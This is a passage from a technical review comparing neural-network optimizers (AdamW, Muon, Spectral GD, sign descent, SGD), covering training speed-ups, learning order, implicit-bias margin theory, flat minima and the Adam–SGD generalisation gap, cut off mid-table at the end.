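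Wen and colleagues suspected that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. In a widely copied training recipe for a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. Using the same settings for all optimizers doesn't solve the problem, because their best settings differ. Lion, which is related to sign descent, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

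They therefore tuned each of eleven optimizers separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped, on models with 130 to 520 million weights. For the largest models, with 1.2 billion weights, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones. They defined the speed-up as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. This ratio doesn't count the extra computation in each step, which is below 10% in good implementations of matrix-based optimizers.

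No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Muon and other matrix-based methods were about 1.3 times as fast in models with up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, the advantage in loss no longer showed up on tests of reading and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98% after training on 193 billion tokens (pieces of text). A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion weights, when trained on the amount of text usually considered optimal for that size, though this is a long extrapolation from models a sixth as large.

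Which optimizer is best also depends on the amount of training text. Muon was the best of the eleven when training used one to four times the standard amount of about 20 tokens per weight. At eight times the standard amount, two other matrix-based optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it. Rankings could also flip as the learning rate fell towards the end of a run, so the optimizer that leads halfway through may not finish best.

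A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues from the same period instead ranked two refinements of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000, and small batches favour methods that average out noise. A personal experiment by lucaslingle on a model with 1.2 billion weights also found very little difference between AdamW and Muon, with best validation losses of 2.516 and 2.514. lucaslingle considers this a meaningful win for Muon, but the gap is smaller than the 0.003 improvement that Wen and colleagues required before they accepted a new setting.

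Developers of much larger models have still adopted Muon. Wen and colleagues name Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained with a variant called MuonClip. Dragutinović and colleagues add DeepSeek-V4 and the small open project NanoChat. They also report that GLM-5's developers found Muon worked better when applied to each attention head separately than to all heads at once. PyTorch, the standard library for training networks, now includes Muon, with an option that rescales its updates so that users can keep the learning rate they had tuned for AdamW. Muon's use in such large models suggests that, contrary to the extrapolation, its benefit doesn't vanish there, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison with equal tuning would be.

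Wen and colleagues also found that training loss and loss on unseen text rose and fell together in roughly the same way for every optimizer. So they found no sign that the faster optimizers generalise worse on ordinary text, but they measured only the loss, not what the models learned first.

### Spectral GD learns every component at once

In the two-layer linear network, GD changes a component's two weights, p and q, at the rates q(s − pq) and p(s − pq), where s is the component's target strength. These rates are also the singular values of the two layers' gradients, provided the components do not interfere. Spectral GD replaces every nonzero singular value with 1, so that

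dp/dt = 1 and dq/dt = 1

until pq reaches s, when the gradient for that component becomes zero and growth stops. From a start very close to zero, p and q both equal t, and the strength of the component is

**a = min(t², s).**

The growth rate no longer depends on the target s, which only determines when growth ends, at t = √s. Dragutinović and colleagues prove this result and credit the main idea to Vasudeva and colleagues, who had derived it under slightly different assumptions. For components with strengths 4 and 1, the result gives the following.

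| Time | Strong component, share of target | Weak component, share of target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 25% | 7.31 |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 4.50 |
| 1.41 | 50% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With spectral GD, the weak component is fully learned at t = 1, before the strong one is half learned. With GD, the weak component was less than 1% learned when the strong one reached half its target. Under spectral GD, both components grow at the same absolute speed, and the weak one finishes first only because its target is smaller.

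The intermediate solutions also differ. GD passed through a nearly rank-1 solution, but Spectral GD never comes close to the best rank-1 fit and has no second plateau. Its two components are equally strong until t = 1, so the effective rank stays at 2 until then. It then falls to 1.65, the same final value as under GD. Stopping GD early would give a simple approximation containing only the strongest component, while stopping Spectral GD at the same loss would give one containing every component.

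The times in this table are not comparable with those for GD, because GD's step size scales with the size of the gradient and Spectral GD's doesn't. If all the strengths in the data were ten times larger, GD would need roughly a tenth of the time and Spectral GD about three times as long. The 3.45 units that GD needed to half-learn the weak component therefore don't show which optimizer is faster, and only the order of learning can be compared. Smaller initial weights also delay GD's learning of each component, but make almost no difference to Spectral GD.

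GD can train faster without losing the simple-first order. Normalised GD divides the entire gradient by its length, so that every step has the same size. With very small steps, it follows the same path as GD at a different speed. It crosses the plateaus faster but still learns the strong component first. Spectral GD loses the order because it treats different directions equally. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the methods in a one-layer model of classes with unequal frequencies. There too, normalised GD favoured the dominant components, while Spectral GD learned all components at the same rate.

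GD needs at least two layers to learn components in clearly separate stages, but with Spectral GD, adding layers brings their finishing times closer together. In an L-layer model trained with Spectral GD, a component's learned strength grows as t^L, so a component with target strength s finishes at time s^(1/L). A component of strength 4 therefore takes four times as long as one of strength 1 in a one-layer model, twice as long with two layers, and about 1.4 times as long with four. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that depth narrows this gap.

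These formulas assume tiny initial weights, very small steps, gradients computed on all the data, and inputs, outputs and initial weights that share the same main directions (joint diagonalizability). Vasudeva and colleagues tested this last condition in their one-layer model with a limited number of samples and random initial weights, and the measured curves stayed close to the theory. Muon with momentum also learned the components at similar rates. Computing gradients on all the data may be a more important assumption, because Jacobs and Burkholz found that the noise of small batches can bring back a sequential order.

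Once a component is almost learned, its remaining gradient is tiny but rarely exactly zero, and Muon's orthogonalization scales it up to full strength. Dragutinović and colleagues saw this make components oscillate around their targets when steps were of ordinary size, and adding momentum did not stop the oscillation. Their linear networks still reached the correct solution, but the researchers suspect that Muon may be less robust at high learning rates in harder problems.

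### Attention heads that grow together

Dragutinović and colleagues extended the comparison to linear attention. The model sees a sequence of input vectors, each paired with the number a hidden linear rule assigns it, and must apply the same rule to a new vector. Each head contains a value weight, a key vector and a query vector, which the model multiplies together. If all three have size v, the head contributes v³.

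Early in training, GD increases v at the rate λ²v², where λ is the variance of the inputs along the head's direction. The head therefore stays small until about t = 1/(λ²v₀), where v₀ is its starting size. If two heads with variances 2 and 1 both start at 0.01, the first takes off at around t = 25 and the second at around t = 100. When the first takes off, the second has grown from 0.010 to about 0.013, and its contribution is still around two millionths.

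Under Spectral GD, v grows at a constant rate of 1 for every head. With very long sequences, a head is complete when v³ reaches 1/λ, so the two heads finish at t = 0.79 and t = 1. When the first finishes, the second head's v³ is already at half its target. Here the head with the larger variance finishes first under both optimizers, because a larger variance means a smaller target. So Spectral GD does not always learn the weakest first, but it learns everything together in both models.

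The theorem needs strong assumptions. The three sizes in each head must start equal and tiny, the number of heads must match the number of input dimensions, and every head must already point along its own main direction of the data. The last condition is not very restrictive under GD, because small random heads turn towards the strongest direction by themselves. It is more restrictive under Spectral GD, which grows a head equally in all directions and so does not align it. The theorem also assumes that Spectral GD orthogonalizes compact matrices that leave out the weights irrelevant to the task. Leaving out these weights changes Spectral GD's path but not GD's.

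Simulations that relaxed these conditions gave broadly similar results. With full weight matrices, the heads still grew together. With 20 heads and only two input dimensions, GD used as many heads as the task required and left the others near zero, while the spectral method used all 20. The simulations were small, and the theory doesn't cover the softmax step in real attention.

### How much of this applies to Adam?

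Adam rescales each weight separately, so it can mix the components during training even if they start out aligned with the data. This makes the singular values hard to follow, so Dragutinović and colleagues give an exact result only for sign descent, a simplification of Adam, on a diagonal linear network, where each component has its own weights. In such a network, the singular values coincide with the matrix entries, so sign descent and Spectral GD follow identical paths, and neither learns the strongest components first.

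Simplified Adam (sign descent) can keep this order even when GD and spectral GD don't. Suppose a one-layer linear network starts from zero and must learn the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose components have strengths 3 and 1. Sign descent raises all four entries at the same speed until they equal 1 at t = 1, when the strong component is two-thirds learned and the weak one has not started. The two off-diagonal entries then stop, the other two continue, and both components finish at t = 2. Spectral GD finishes the weak component at t = 1, with the strong one only a third learned. GD learns the same share of both throughout.

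The example is artificial, but it shows that the order in which Adam learns components depends on how the data are represented. Adam learns the components together if they line up with individual weights, but the order can be quite different if each component is spread over many weights. Sign descent also leaves out Adam's running averages, which shorten the steps of weights whose gradients keep changing sign. Adam therefore does not seem to generally follow GD's order, but it would be too strong to say that it behaves like Muon.

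Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compared SGD and Adam directly, using a different notion of simplicity. Each network learns a mapping that gives four objects (a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle) a two-digit binary label each, so there are 256 possible mappings. In a simple mapping, the first digit might stand for colour and the second for shape. In a complicated one, the labels follow no such system, and a description has to list them one by one. Ren trained a separate network on each mapping and correlated the length of the mapping's description, in bits, with the time the network took to learn it. A positive correlation means that networks learned simpler mappings faster.

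| Input and network | Correlation under SGD | Correlation under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Short codes, fully connected | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Longer codes, fully connected | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Images, fully connected | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Images, ResNet | 0.67 | −0.51 |

These figures are for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In fully connected networks, the two optimizers showed a similar preference. It also held with squared error, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.64. The exception was a small ResNet trained on images, in which Adam learned the simpler mappings more slowly. Ren takes this as a hint that the bias depends on the network and optimizer together, but doesn't settle on an explanation.

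The reversal is hard to interpret. A second measure of simplicity, based on whether similar objects receive similar labels, had almost no correlation with learning time for the ResNet under Adam. With squared error, it had no reliable correlation for the ResNet under SGD either. All the networks used a default learning rate of 0.001 with both optimizers, and each dataset contained only four examples. Since each network learned a single mapping, the experiment shows which tasks are quick to learn under each optimizer, but not which of several patterns in the same data a network learns first.

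## Do the final solutions differ, or only the path to them?

Two optimizers that learn in a different order can still end at the same solution. If only one solution fits the data, the choice of optimizer affects the result only when training stops early. If many solutions fit, as in the two-weight example, the optimizers can end at different ones. The evidence on this is mostly exact theory for linear classifiers, with some small experiments on networks that classify images and 3D shapes.

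### When there is one best solution

In the two-layer linear network with components of strengths 4 and 1, only one product of the weight matrices gives zero loss, and GD and Spectral GD both reach it. But if training stops early, when the loss falls to 0.5, GD has learned about 95% of the strong component and 2% of the weak one, while Spectral GD has learned 75% of the strong component and all of the weak one.

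Vasudeva and colleagues also found that GD, normalised GD and Spectral GD all converge to the same weights in their one-layer model of unequal classes. In that model, one optimizer can therefore have an advantage over another only if training stops early, which is common in practice.

### Why a classifier's weights keep growing

Classification often allows many solutions. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of the score w·x (each input number times its weight, added up). The usual loss for one example is

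log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y(w·x).

A correct prediction has a positive z. The data are linearly separable if some weights w classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every z and lowers the loss, so the loss can approach zero but never reach it, and the weights grow without limit. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of w, not its size, and many directions separate the data.

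Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that GD converges to the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, which equals the smallest z among the training examples divided by the length of w.

This happens because an example's influence on the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−z). An example with z = 5 has about 150 times the influence of one with z = 10. These differences widen as the weights grow, until the examples nearest to the boundary supply almost the whole gradient and push the boundary away from themselves. Unlike with squared error, the starting point doesn't affect the final direction. The learning rate doesn't affect it either, if it is small enough.

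Convergence is very slow, however. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the margin falls short of its maximum by an amount of order 1/log t. Halving that shortfall means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 400 and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the held-out loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts such a rise, because growing weights make a classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes. The error also changed in the predicted direction, but only slightly.

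### Each optimizer has its own margin

A classifier's margin depends on the norm used to measure the size of its weights. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, studied linear classifiers with any number of classes, whose weights form a matrix W. For these classifiers, the margin is the smallest gap between the correct class's score and a rival's, divided by a norm of W. They proved that sign descent and Adam maximise the margin in the max norm, and that Spectral GD maximises it in the spectral norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) had already proved the two-class result for Adam.

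| Optimizer | Norm | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | Euclidean (Frobenius) | square root of the sum of the squared entries | √(Σ Wᵢⱼ²) |
| Adam, sign descent | max | largest entry, ignoring signs | max ∣Wᵢⱼ∣ |
| Muon, Spectral GD | spectral | largest singular value | σ₁(W) |

Bernstein and Newhouse used these norms to derive the update rules. The connection is easiest to see for sign descent, which changes each entry by exactly the learning rate. If the weights start at zero and the learning rates so far add up to T, no entry can be larger than T. Fan and colleagues show that the smallest score gap grows approximately as γT, where γ is the largest possible max-norm margin. The margin, which is this gap divided by the max norm of the weights, therefore tends to γ.

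The three optimizers differ even on a single training example. Suppose the input is a two-by-two image with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and label +1, and the score is the sum of the pixels, each multiplied by its own weight. The gradient always points the same way, so each optimizer moves the weights in a straight line from zero.

| Optimizer | Rows of the final direction | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin | Spectral margin | Effective rank |
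|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | (2, 1), (1, 2) | **3.16** | 5 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 3 | **6** | 3 | 1 |
| Spectral GD | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2.83 | 4 | **4** | 2 |

Each optimizer finds the classifier with the largest margin in its own norm, and these classifiers have different decision boundaries. For a new image with rows (1, −1) and (−2, 1), the scores are +1 under GD, −1 under Adam and +2 under Spectral GD, so Adam's classifier puts the image in a different class from the other two. When the two diagonal pixels add up to 2, as they do here, GD's prediction changes if the other two pixels add up to less than −4, and Adam's changes if they add up to less than −2. Spectral GD's prediction doesn't change because its classifier gives those pixels zero weight.

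Spectral GD ends with two equal singular values, while Adam's solution has a lower effective rank than either GD's or Spectral GD's. So a fast optimizer doesn't necessarily end at a higher-rank solution than GD.

### The extension to networks

Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended the theory beyond linear models in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. It is smooth if its gradient has no sudden jumps. Networks whose neurons square the output of a ReLU can meet both conditions, but ordinary ReLU networks are not smooth.

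For such networks, Muon favours a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer, and Adam relative to the largest single weight. "Favours" is weaker than "maximises". The final direction satisfies the local conditions for a maximum (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions), but solutions with smaller margins can satisfy them too. The proof also assumes that

- training uses all the data at every step, and the steps are infinitely small;
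- the direction of the weights converges, with a positive margin;
- the learning rate decays, but slowly enough that its total is infinite (in a two-layer network it must fall faster than 1/√t);
- Muon orthogonalizes exactly, and Adam has no small constant in its denominator.

Gronich and Vardi also analysed the usual combination of Muon for the weight matrices and Adam for everything else. The norm is then the larger of two quantities: the largest absolute value of any weight trained by Adam, and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix multiplied by the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's. Changing this ratio therefore changes which solution the combination is biased towards.

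The main experiment trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd, stopping when the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised GD reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest max-norm margins. The directions of the weights had nearly stopped changing by halfway through training, which supports the assumption that they converge. Ordinary ReLU networks showed the same pattern, although they appeared to violate a condition that the proof needs in the non-smooth case.

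### Practical Adam and Muon drift back towards GD

The constant in Adam's denominator, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, has no visible effect while gradients are much larger than it. But on separable data the gradients shrink towards zero. Once they are far below the constant, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number, so it moves like GD and eventually maximizes the Euclidean margin, as GD does.

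Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. With a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, the time before the updates start to resemble GD's grows as the square of log(1/ε), where ε is the constant. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest max-norm margin. The time it takes to reach a given Euclidean margin higher than any max-norm solution can have grows as a power of 1/ε. Replacing 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻¹⁶ would roughly quadruple the first time but square the second. The second takes longer because the weights are already large and the gradient has nearly vanished, so GD-like steps change the weights' direction very slowly. Fan and colleagues had seen both phases in simulations, and they consider the max-norm result the relevant one because real training rarely lasts long enough for the second phase.

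Muon has a similar constant. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved that practical Muon, with five Newton–Schulz steps and a constant of 10⁻⁷, also reaches the Euclidean margin. Muon divides the momentum matrix by its overall size plus the constant. If the matrix is much smaller than the constant, the result is tiny, and each Newton–Schulz step multiplies its singular values by about 3.44, or about 485 over five steps. This preserves their proportions, so the update points in nearly the same direction as GD's. At the default settings, the momentum matrix's size must be well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for this to happen.

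The theorem's conditions are very restrictive for the standard classification loss. For inputs of length 1 and Muon without momentum, they allow a learning rate of at most about 10⁻⁹. In simulations with a closely related loss, though, Muon approached GD's solution at a learning rate of 0.05. The training example was a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, for which GD's weights have a ratio of 2 and exact Spectral GD's weights have a ratio of 1. Removing the constant did not produce the spectral solution either. With five steps of the usual polynomial, the ratio was between 0.56 and 0.75, so the weaker direction got more weight than the stronger one.

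So with a linear classifier on separable data, practical Adam and Muon can eventually reach the same solution as GD. The max-norm and spectral margins describe a long part of training before that, and training may stop before that part ends.

### Small batches, weight decay and accuracy

Computing gradients on a few examples at a time can also change the final solution. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam maximizes the Euclidean margin if it uses one example per step, and the max-norm margin if it uses them all. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) proved that methods such as sign descent and Spectral GD may not even classify the training data correctly when they use small batches without momentum. With momentum, these methods approximately maximize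 the margin they would maximize with full batches, and the approximation improves with larger batches or with averaging gradients over more steps.

Weight decay changes the limit more directly because it stops the weights from growing forever. Without it, the spectral norms of Muon's weight matrices drift upward in language-model training, as Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) note in *Muown*. Suppose each step of Muon shrinks W by the fraction ηλ, where λ is the decay strength, and adds an update with a spectral norm of at most η. When the spectral norm of W exceeds 1/λ, the shrinkage is larger than the addition, so with λ = 0.1 the norm settles at 10 or less. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that Muon then minimises the loss subject to this bound. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) gives a similar result for AdamW, with a bound on the largest weight. The optimizer's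 norm still influences the solution, but by bounding the size of the weights.

The margin theorems may not determine a unique solution, even where they apply. If the training image has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), every weight matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, d), where d is between −1 and 1, has the largest possible spectral margin. These matrices can classify new images differently. The maximum-margin solution under the Euclidean norm is always unique, and in this case it has d = 0.

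A larger margin also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Margins in different norms are not comparable, so Adam's margin of 6 in the example is no better than Spectral GD's 4. In a linear experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues with 20 classes of unequal size, normalised GD, sign descent and Spectral GD all approached the largest margin in their own norm. But stopping Spectral GD before it reached that margin gave the best accuracy averaged over classes. Fan and Szepesvári likewise found that Adam's late shift towards the Euclidean margin can improve or worsen accuracy, depending on the data.

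### Do flat minima generalise better?

Final solutions can also be compared by how steeply the loss rises around them. A minimum is flat if moving the weights a little barely changes the loss, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. A popular hypothesis is that SGD generalises well because it finds flat minima. Random variation between batches tends to knock the weights out of sharp minima but not flat ones. Flat minima would generalise better because the loss on new data differs slightly from the training loss, and a small shift in the position of a flat minimum barely changes the loss at the weights SGD found.

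Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that the sharpness of a ReLU network depends on how its weights express the function. Suppose a model multiplies its input by p, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by q. It should output 1 for the input 1, so any positive p and q with pq = 1 fit exactly. With half the squared error as the loss, the largest curvature at these solutions is p² + q², which is 2 at p = q = 1 but about 100 at p = 10 and q = 0.1. Both models compute the same function, so they must generalise equally well.

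This objection rules out sharpness as an explanation by itself, but flatness could still correlate with good generalisation among the networks that training produces. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, examined this in two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and methods that seek flatness sometimes find solutions that generalise well and sometimes don't.

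In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Stupariu and Manolache (2026) compared Adam and Muon on ModelNet40, a collection of 3D shapes in 40 classes. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each optimizer and trained three kinds of network four times each. They also estimated the curvature in the steepest direction for one representative run per optimizer and network.

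| Network | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, Muon | Curvature, Adam | Curvature, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | 76.9% | 82.1% | 27 | 129 |
| PointNet | 84.5% | 87.2% | 33 | 714 |
| DGCNN | 87.1% | 89.1% | 12 | 136 |

Every network was more accurate when trained with Muon, but ended at a point 5 to 22 times as sharp. Total curvature across all directions was also 4 to 15 times as high. On corrupted shapes, the networks trained with Muon were still more accurate, by 2.6 to 4.4 percentage points. The increase in curvature didn't track the gain in accuracy, since EGNN gained the most accuracy and had the smallest increase in curvature.

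These results contradict the simple rule that flatter solutions are better. They don't directly test the claim about SGD's noise, because the study didn't include SGD. The study also compared each run's most accurate checkpoint instead of matching the training loss, which matters because a classifier's curvature changes as its confidence grows. Two-dimensional plots of the loss looked smoother around Muon's solutions despite their higher curvature, so a solution can look flatter than another without measuring flatter.

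Muon's advantage was less consistent on molecules. Muon had a lower average error than Adam on 9 of 12 properties in one dataset, often by less than the variation between runs, and did worse than Adam on another dataset. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) describes the reasons for such differences as mostly unclear.

Stupariu and Manolache also found that Muon's weight matrices had higher stable and effective ranks than Adam's in most layers of all three shape classifiers. In EGNN's final layer, the effective rank of the internal representations was about twice as high with Muon as with Adam. These higher ranks agree with the preference for even singular values in the linear theory, and they appeared after training of ordinary length. The study doesn't establish that they caused the better accuracy.

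## Does SGD generalise better than Adam?

After 2017, many researchers believed that Adam trains faster but SGD generalises better. Later experiments closed much of the reported gap by tuning Adam more widely, and exact results for linear models show that either kind of optimizer can generalise better, depending on the data. For language models, researchers now debate whether SGD can reach a competitive loss at all, and have run experiments on models of up to 7 billion weights.

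### A problem on which Adam fails

Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem that SGD solves perfectly and Adam does not. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with +1 somewhat more common, and the following input features:

- one feature equal to the label;
- two constant features, always equal to 1;
- private features, which equal 1 in this example and 0 in every other. A positive example has one of these and a negative example has five.

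Only the label feature helps with new examples. The model is linear, starts with all weights at zero and minimises the squared error.

Suppose the training set has two positive examples and one negative. The first gradient step moves each weight in proportion to its feature times the label, summed over the examples. This sum is 3 for the label feature, 1 for each constant feature, and 1 or −1 for each private feature. GD keeps the weights in these proportions throughout training, whereas Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp give every weight the same magnitude, as in the two-weight example.

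| | GD and SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the label feature | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Weight of each constant feature | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Weight of a positive example's private feature | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Weight of each of a negative example's private features | −1/6 | −1/4 |
| Score of a new positive example | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Score of a new negative example | −1/6 | **1/4** |

Both solutions fit the training labels exactly. But a new example's private features never occurred in training, so their weights are still zero and only the first three features affect the score. In Adam's solution, the two constant features outweigh the label feature, so a new negative example gets a positive score. The negative training example gets a negative score only because of its five private features.

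The same happens with larger training sets. If positive examples are in the majority, Adam calls every new example positive, so its error rate equals the share of negative examples, which can be close to half. GD makes no mistakes as long as the training set contains both classes. (The paper's general formula for GD's weights has an arithmetic slip, but it doesn't affect this conclusion.)

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their problem is deliberately extreme. It gives each example either one or five private features so that weights of equal magnitude fit the data exactly. The opposite can happen in the earlier two-weight example: if the true rule gives both inputs equal weight, the sign-based solution is exactly right and GD's is wrong. Their construction therefore proves that Adam can generalise much worse than SGD, but not that it usually does.

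Their experiments on deep networks are better evidence about what usually happens. On CIFAR-10, SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best of the adaptive methods. SGD also ended with the lower training error, so generalisation doesn't explain the whole difference. The results for two models that analyse sentence structure separate training performance from generalisation more clearly. In one, Adam had among the best training results but the worst results on held-out sentences. In the other, the held-out scores were nearly equal, with Adam peaking at 91.11 after 6 passes through the data and SGD at 91.24 after 31. On a character-level model of *War and Peace*, RMSProp came close to SGD.

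### Tuning and weight decay

Wilson and colleagues tuned the initial learning rate and the schedule for reducing it, but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, reproduced the CIFAR-10 ranking with the original code and tuning method. When they also tuned momentum and ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, all the optimizers reached nearly the same test error.

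This is what the mathematics would lead us to expect, because Adam moves like GD when gradients are far smaller than ε, and a large enough ε ensures this from the start of training. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 0.1 and 0.001. With ε = 10 instead of the usual 10⁻⁸, Adam's denominators (√v + ε) are 10.1 and 10.001, so the first weight's step is about 99 times as large as the second's, compared with 100 times under SGD. A learning rate ten times SGD's makes up for the larger denominators. Adam therefore gets arbitrarily close to SGD with momentum as ε grows and the learning rate is scaled to match.

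With the right settings, Adam can thus nearly reproduce any run of SGD with momentum. A thorough enough search for the Adam settings with the lowest error on held-out data will therefore find a run that isn't meaningfully worse on those data than the best SGD run. The same holds for training speed or any other measure, provided the search optimises that measure.

This argument doesn't apply to Adam with ε fixed at 10⁻⁸, which Choi and colleagues count as a different optimizer. It also doesn't show that rescaling each weight's gradient is harmless, because tuning can succeed by making ε so large that the rescaling effectively disappears. Their best ImageNet result, 77.1% accuracy with a ResNet-50, came from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε = 9,475. Gradients are normally far smaller than that, so this run almost certainly behaved like SGD with a form of momentum.

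Imitating SGD was not always necessary, though. In Choi and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 setup, tuning only the learning-rate schedule made the optimizers' test errors indistinguishable. On a transformer language model, Adam had a clear advantage and needed only a quarter as many steps as SGD without momentum to reach the same final result. The hyperparameter searches took tens to hundreds of runs per task, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

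Weight decay is another setting that doesn't carry over from SGD to Adam. Under SGD, adding the penalty (λ/2)w² to the loss adds λw to the gradient, which shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step. Adam divides this extra term by √v along with the rest of the gradient. A weight whose gradients are typically 100 times larger than another's therefore shrinks about 100 times more slowly, relative to its size. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in 2017, avoids this by keeping weight decay separate from the gradient. This change often improves generalisation, according to *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares what networks learn under Muon, Adam and SGD.

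### Label noise and alignment

Differences in tuning can explain why experiments disagree, but not which optimizer's solution generalises better once both fit the training data. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) calculates exactly how well the solutions found by GD and natural gradient descent (NGD) generalise in very large linear regression problems with more weights than examples. In this setting, NGD multiplies the gradient by a fixed preconditioner, the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this means dividing each weight's gradient by the variance of its input.

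In the two-weight example, the input is (2, 1) and the correct output is 5. Suppose that across all possible examples the two inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 4 and 1. Starting from zero, GD ends at (2, 1). NGD divides the two components of the gradient by these variances, so it moves along (0.5, 1) and ends at (1.25, 2.5). The expected squared error on new inputs is four times the squared error in the first weight plus the squared error in the second.

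| | GD | NGD |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reached | (2, 1) | (1.25, 2.5) |
| Bias if the true weights are (2, 1) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Bias if the true weights are (1, 3) | 8 | 0.5 |
| Variance if the label noise has variance 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

Bias here is the error that remains after averaging over the label noise, and variance is the extra error that the noise causes. Both sets of true weights give 5 on the training example, so we can't tell from the data which set is correct. GD does better if the output depends more on the first input, which varies more, and NGD does better if the output depends mainly on the input that varies less. NGD is less sensitive to a wrong label in either case.

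Amari and colleagues proved general versions of these results. They showed that NGD has the lowest variance in a broad class of fixed preconditioners. With three weights per example, for instance, its variance is half that of the label noise. If the model can't express the true rule, the part it misses acts much like extra label noise, which again favours NGD.

Which preconditioner gives the lowest bias depends on the true weights. GD has lower bias than NGD when the weights are all of similar typical size, but NGD has lower bias when they are largest for the inputs that vary least. Since nobody knows the true weights in advance, no preconditioner is the best choice for every task. Pascanu and colleagues summarise the paper as favouring preconditioning when labels are noisy and first-order methods when they aren't, but this leaves out that NGD can be better even with clean labels, depending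 on how the true weights line up with the variation in the inputs.

Because variance grows during training, GD with early stopping can do better than NGD even if NGD would have had the lower error at the end.

Amari and colleagues saw the same trends in small two-layer networks compared at nearly zero training error. As they added label noise, both optimizers generalised worse, but GD's performance declined faster. NGD's advantage, however, requires the covariance of the whole input distribution, which they estimated from up to 100,000 unlabelled images. In the linear model, a preconditioner computed from the training inputs alone gives the same solution as GD.

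These results don't settle the dispute about Adam, whose preconditioner changes at every step and depends on past gradients, but they do show why no optimizer should be expected to generalise best on every problem. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) extends this point to out-of-distribution data, reporting better results when the preconditioner emphasises features that stay predictive and suppresses spurious ones.

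### SGD and Adam on current networks

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic recent comparison, in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*. They used SGD with momentum throughout, and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers. They mainly measured training loss, but many runs went through the data only once. In those runs, the loss on each batch is computed before the model has trained on it, so training loss is also a fair guide to performance on unseen data.

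One experiment converted a ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, step by step towards ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers. Each version was trained on a set of about 14 million images.

| Network | Final loss, Adam | Final loss, SGD | SGD relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | 13% lower |
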